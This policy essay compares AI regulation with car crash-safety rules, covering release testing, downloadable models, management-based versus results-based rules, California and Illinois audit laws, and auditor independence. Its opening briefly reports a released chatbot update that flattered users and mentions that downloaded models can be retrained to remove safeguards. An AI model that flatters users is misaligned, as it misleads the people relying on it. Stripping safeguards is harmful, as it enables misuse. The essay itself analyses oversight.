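OpenAI described what went wrong before the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that informed the release decision specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the update and later added such a test. IIHS made a similar correction when it began crashing the passenger's side of cars.

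The fault was also easy to notice, because it affected ordinary conversations and people posted examples online. A rarer fault could stay in a hosted model for as long as GM's faulty ignition switch stayed in its cars, because a developer that can withdraw a model within a day still has to learn of the fault first.

OpenAI also acted voluntarily. NHTSA can order a carmaker to recall a dangerous car. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The Illinois law relies on civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Some of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue of more than $500 million, and for them even the higher penalty is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue.

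None of this works for a model that people can download. Once the file is on somebody else's computer, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. For example, Meta announced its first LLaMA language model on 24 February 2023 and offered it only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the files on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

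A downloaded model is in some ways worse than an unrepaired car. NHTSA knows roughly how many recalled cars are still on the road, and owners eventually scrap them, but nobody knows how many copies of a model exist, and the files don't wear out. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, including any correction they have installed. Most people will probably move to newer models in time, which reduces the harm from an old model's ordinary mistakes. That doesn't do much to reduce the danger from a model that can help make a weapon, because somebody who wants that help will keep the old copy. Testing before release therefore matters more for downloadable models than for hosted ones.

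### Should the law set results or require good management?

American crash standards set the results a car must achieve. In *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead argued that such standards work when regulators can specify the result they want and measure whether a company has achieved it. The limit of 700 on the head injury criterion meets both conditions.

A legislature could write a similar rule for AI, such as a maximum percentage of harmful replies on a benchmark like AILuminate. But nobody can tell from that percentage how much harm a model would cause, and the benchmark covers only some of a model's uses.

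Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, favour rules about management because, they argue, AI has too many forms and uses for one fixed set of limits to suit them all. They say the law should instead require each company to look for the risks of its own systems, plan how to reduce them, and keep checking whether the plan works. A leash lets a dog explore while its owner keeps hold of it. In their comparison, the company holds the leash and the regulator checks that it does so properly.

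This approach can deal with a use that no legislator foresaw, because the company has to look for it. But the company may just produce tidy documents, and a regulator without much expertise may find it hard to tell whether a well-written plan is a good one. A carefully managed company can also release a dangerous model. The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles combine management systems with tests of the vehicle.

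Others want private experts to judge the results for the government. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find the best methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve those outcomes.

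This could bring in expertise that governments lack, and methods could change as quickly as the models do. But the government would still have to specify the outcomes and measure whether each private regulator had achieved them. These are the two conditions that Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead described, and they would be no easier to meet when licensing regulators than when regulating the models directly.

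### What California and Illinois chose

California came closest to adopting the idea of private verifiers with SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to publish criteria by the start of 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* says the bill aims to check whether safety measures "perform as intended", and names the organisation Fathom as its sponsor.

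The law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is much more limited than Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. The state doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies. An earlier draft, described by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards and more demanding ones for assessing AI systems, but the signed law includes neither the commission nor the standards.

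The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary and flexible framework. Developers may still have a reason to use it. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, the court can consider that the system went through an audit under a standard the law identifies, though this doesn't settle the case. Crash ratings put similar pressure on carmakers, but through buyers rather than courts.

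California's other new law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must describe its methods, report what it couldn't examine, and avoid checking its own work. It may not assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in the audited work at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the signed law bars individuals from negotiating or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

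Only Illinois requires developers to undergo an audit. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent "safety audits of frontier AI models". The auditor examines the company more than the model, so that description could mislead. Each large developer must write and publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. From 2028, an auditor must check each year whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties and has adequate internal controls.

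The audit could catch a developer that skipped the tests it had promised to run on whether its models help with biological weapons, but not necessarily one that ran every promised test against a far too lenient threshold. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to independent verification. But the auditor mainly verifies how the developer manages risk, so in practice Illinois has followed Coglianese and Crum more closely than the advocates of rules on results.

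| Law | Does it set a result the product must achieve? | What does the tester or auditor examine? | Who chooses the tester or auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash standards | Yes | How the car performs | NHTSA, for its own checks |
| California SB 813 | No | Risks of an AI system, by methods the verifier proposes | Whoever wants an assessment |
| California AB 1405 | No | Internal controls, processes or systems | Normally the audited company, from a state register |
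| Illinois SB 315 | No | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | The developer |

### Does it matter who chooses the auditor?

All three AI laws let the company pay its auditor. Illinois bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and doesn't allow the fee to depend on the findings. SB 813 has a similar rule about fees. But an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

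An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large this effect can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much difference the choice of auditor made by itself.

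Illinois could try the first two changes fairly easily. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the law, so it could collect the auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. The third would be harder. In Gujarat, an engineer could remeasure the same chimney. A second auditor could likewise rerun a developer's tests on the same model, but has no comparable way to check a colleague's opinion that the developer's internal controls are good enough.
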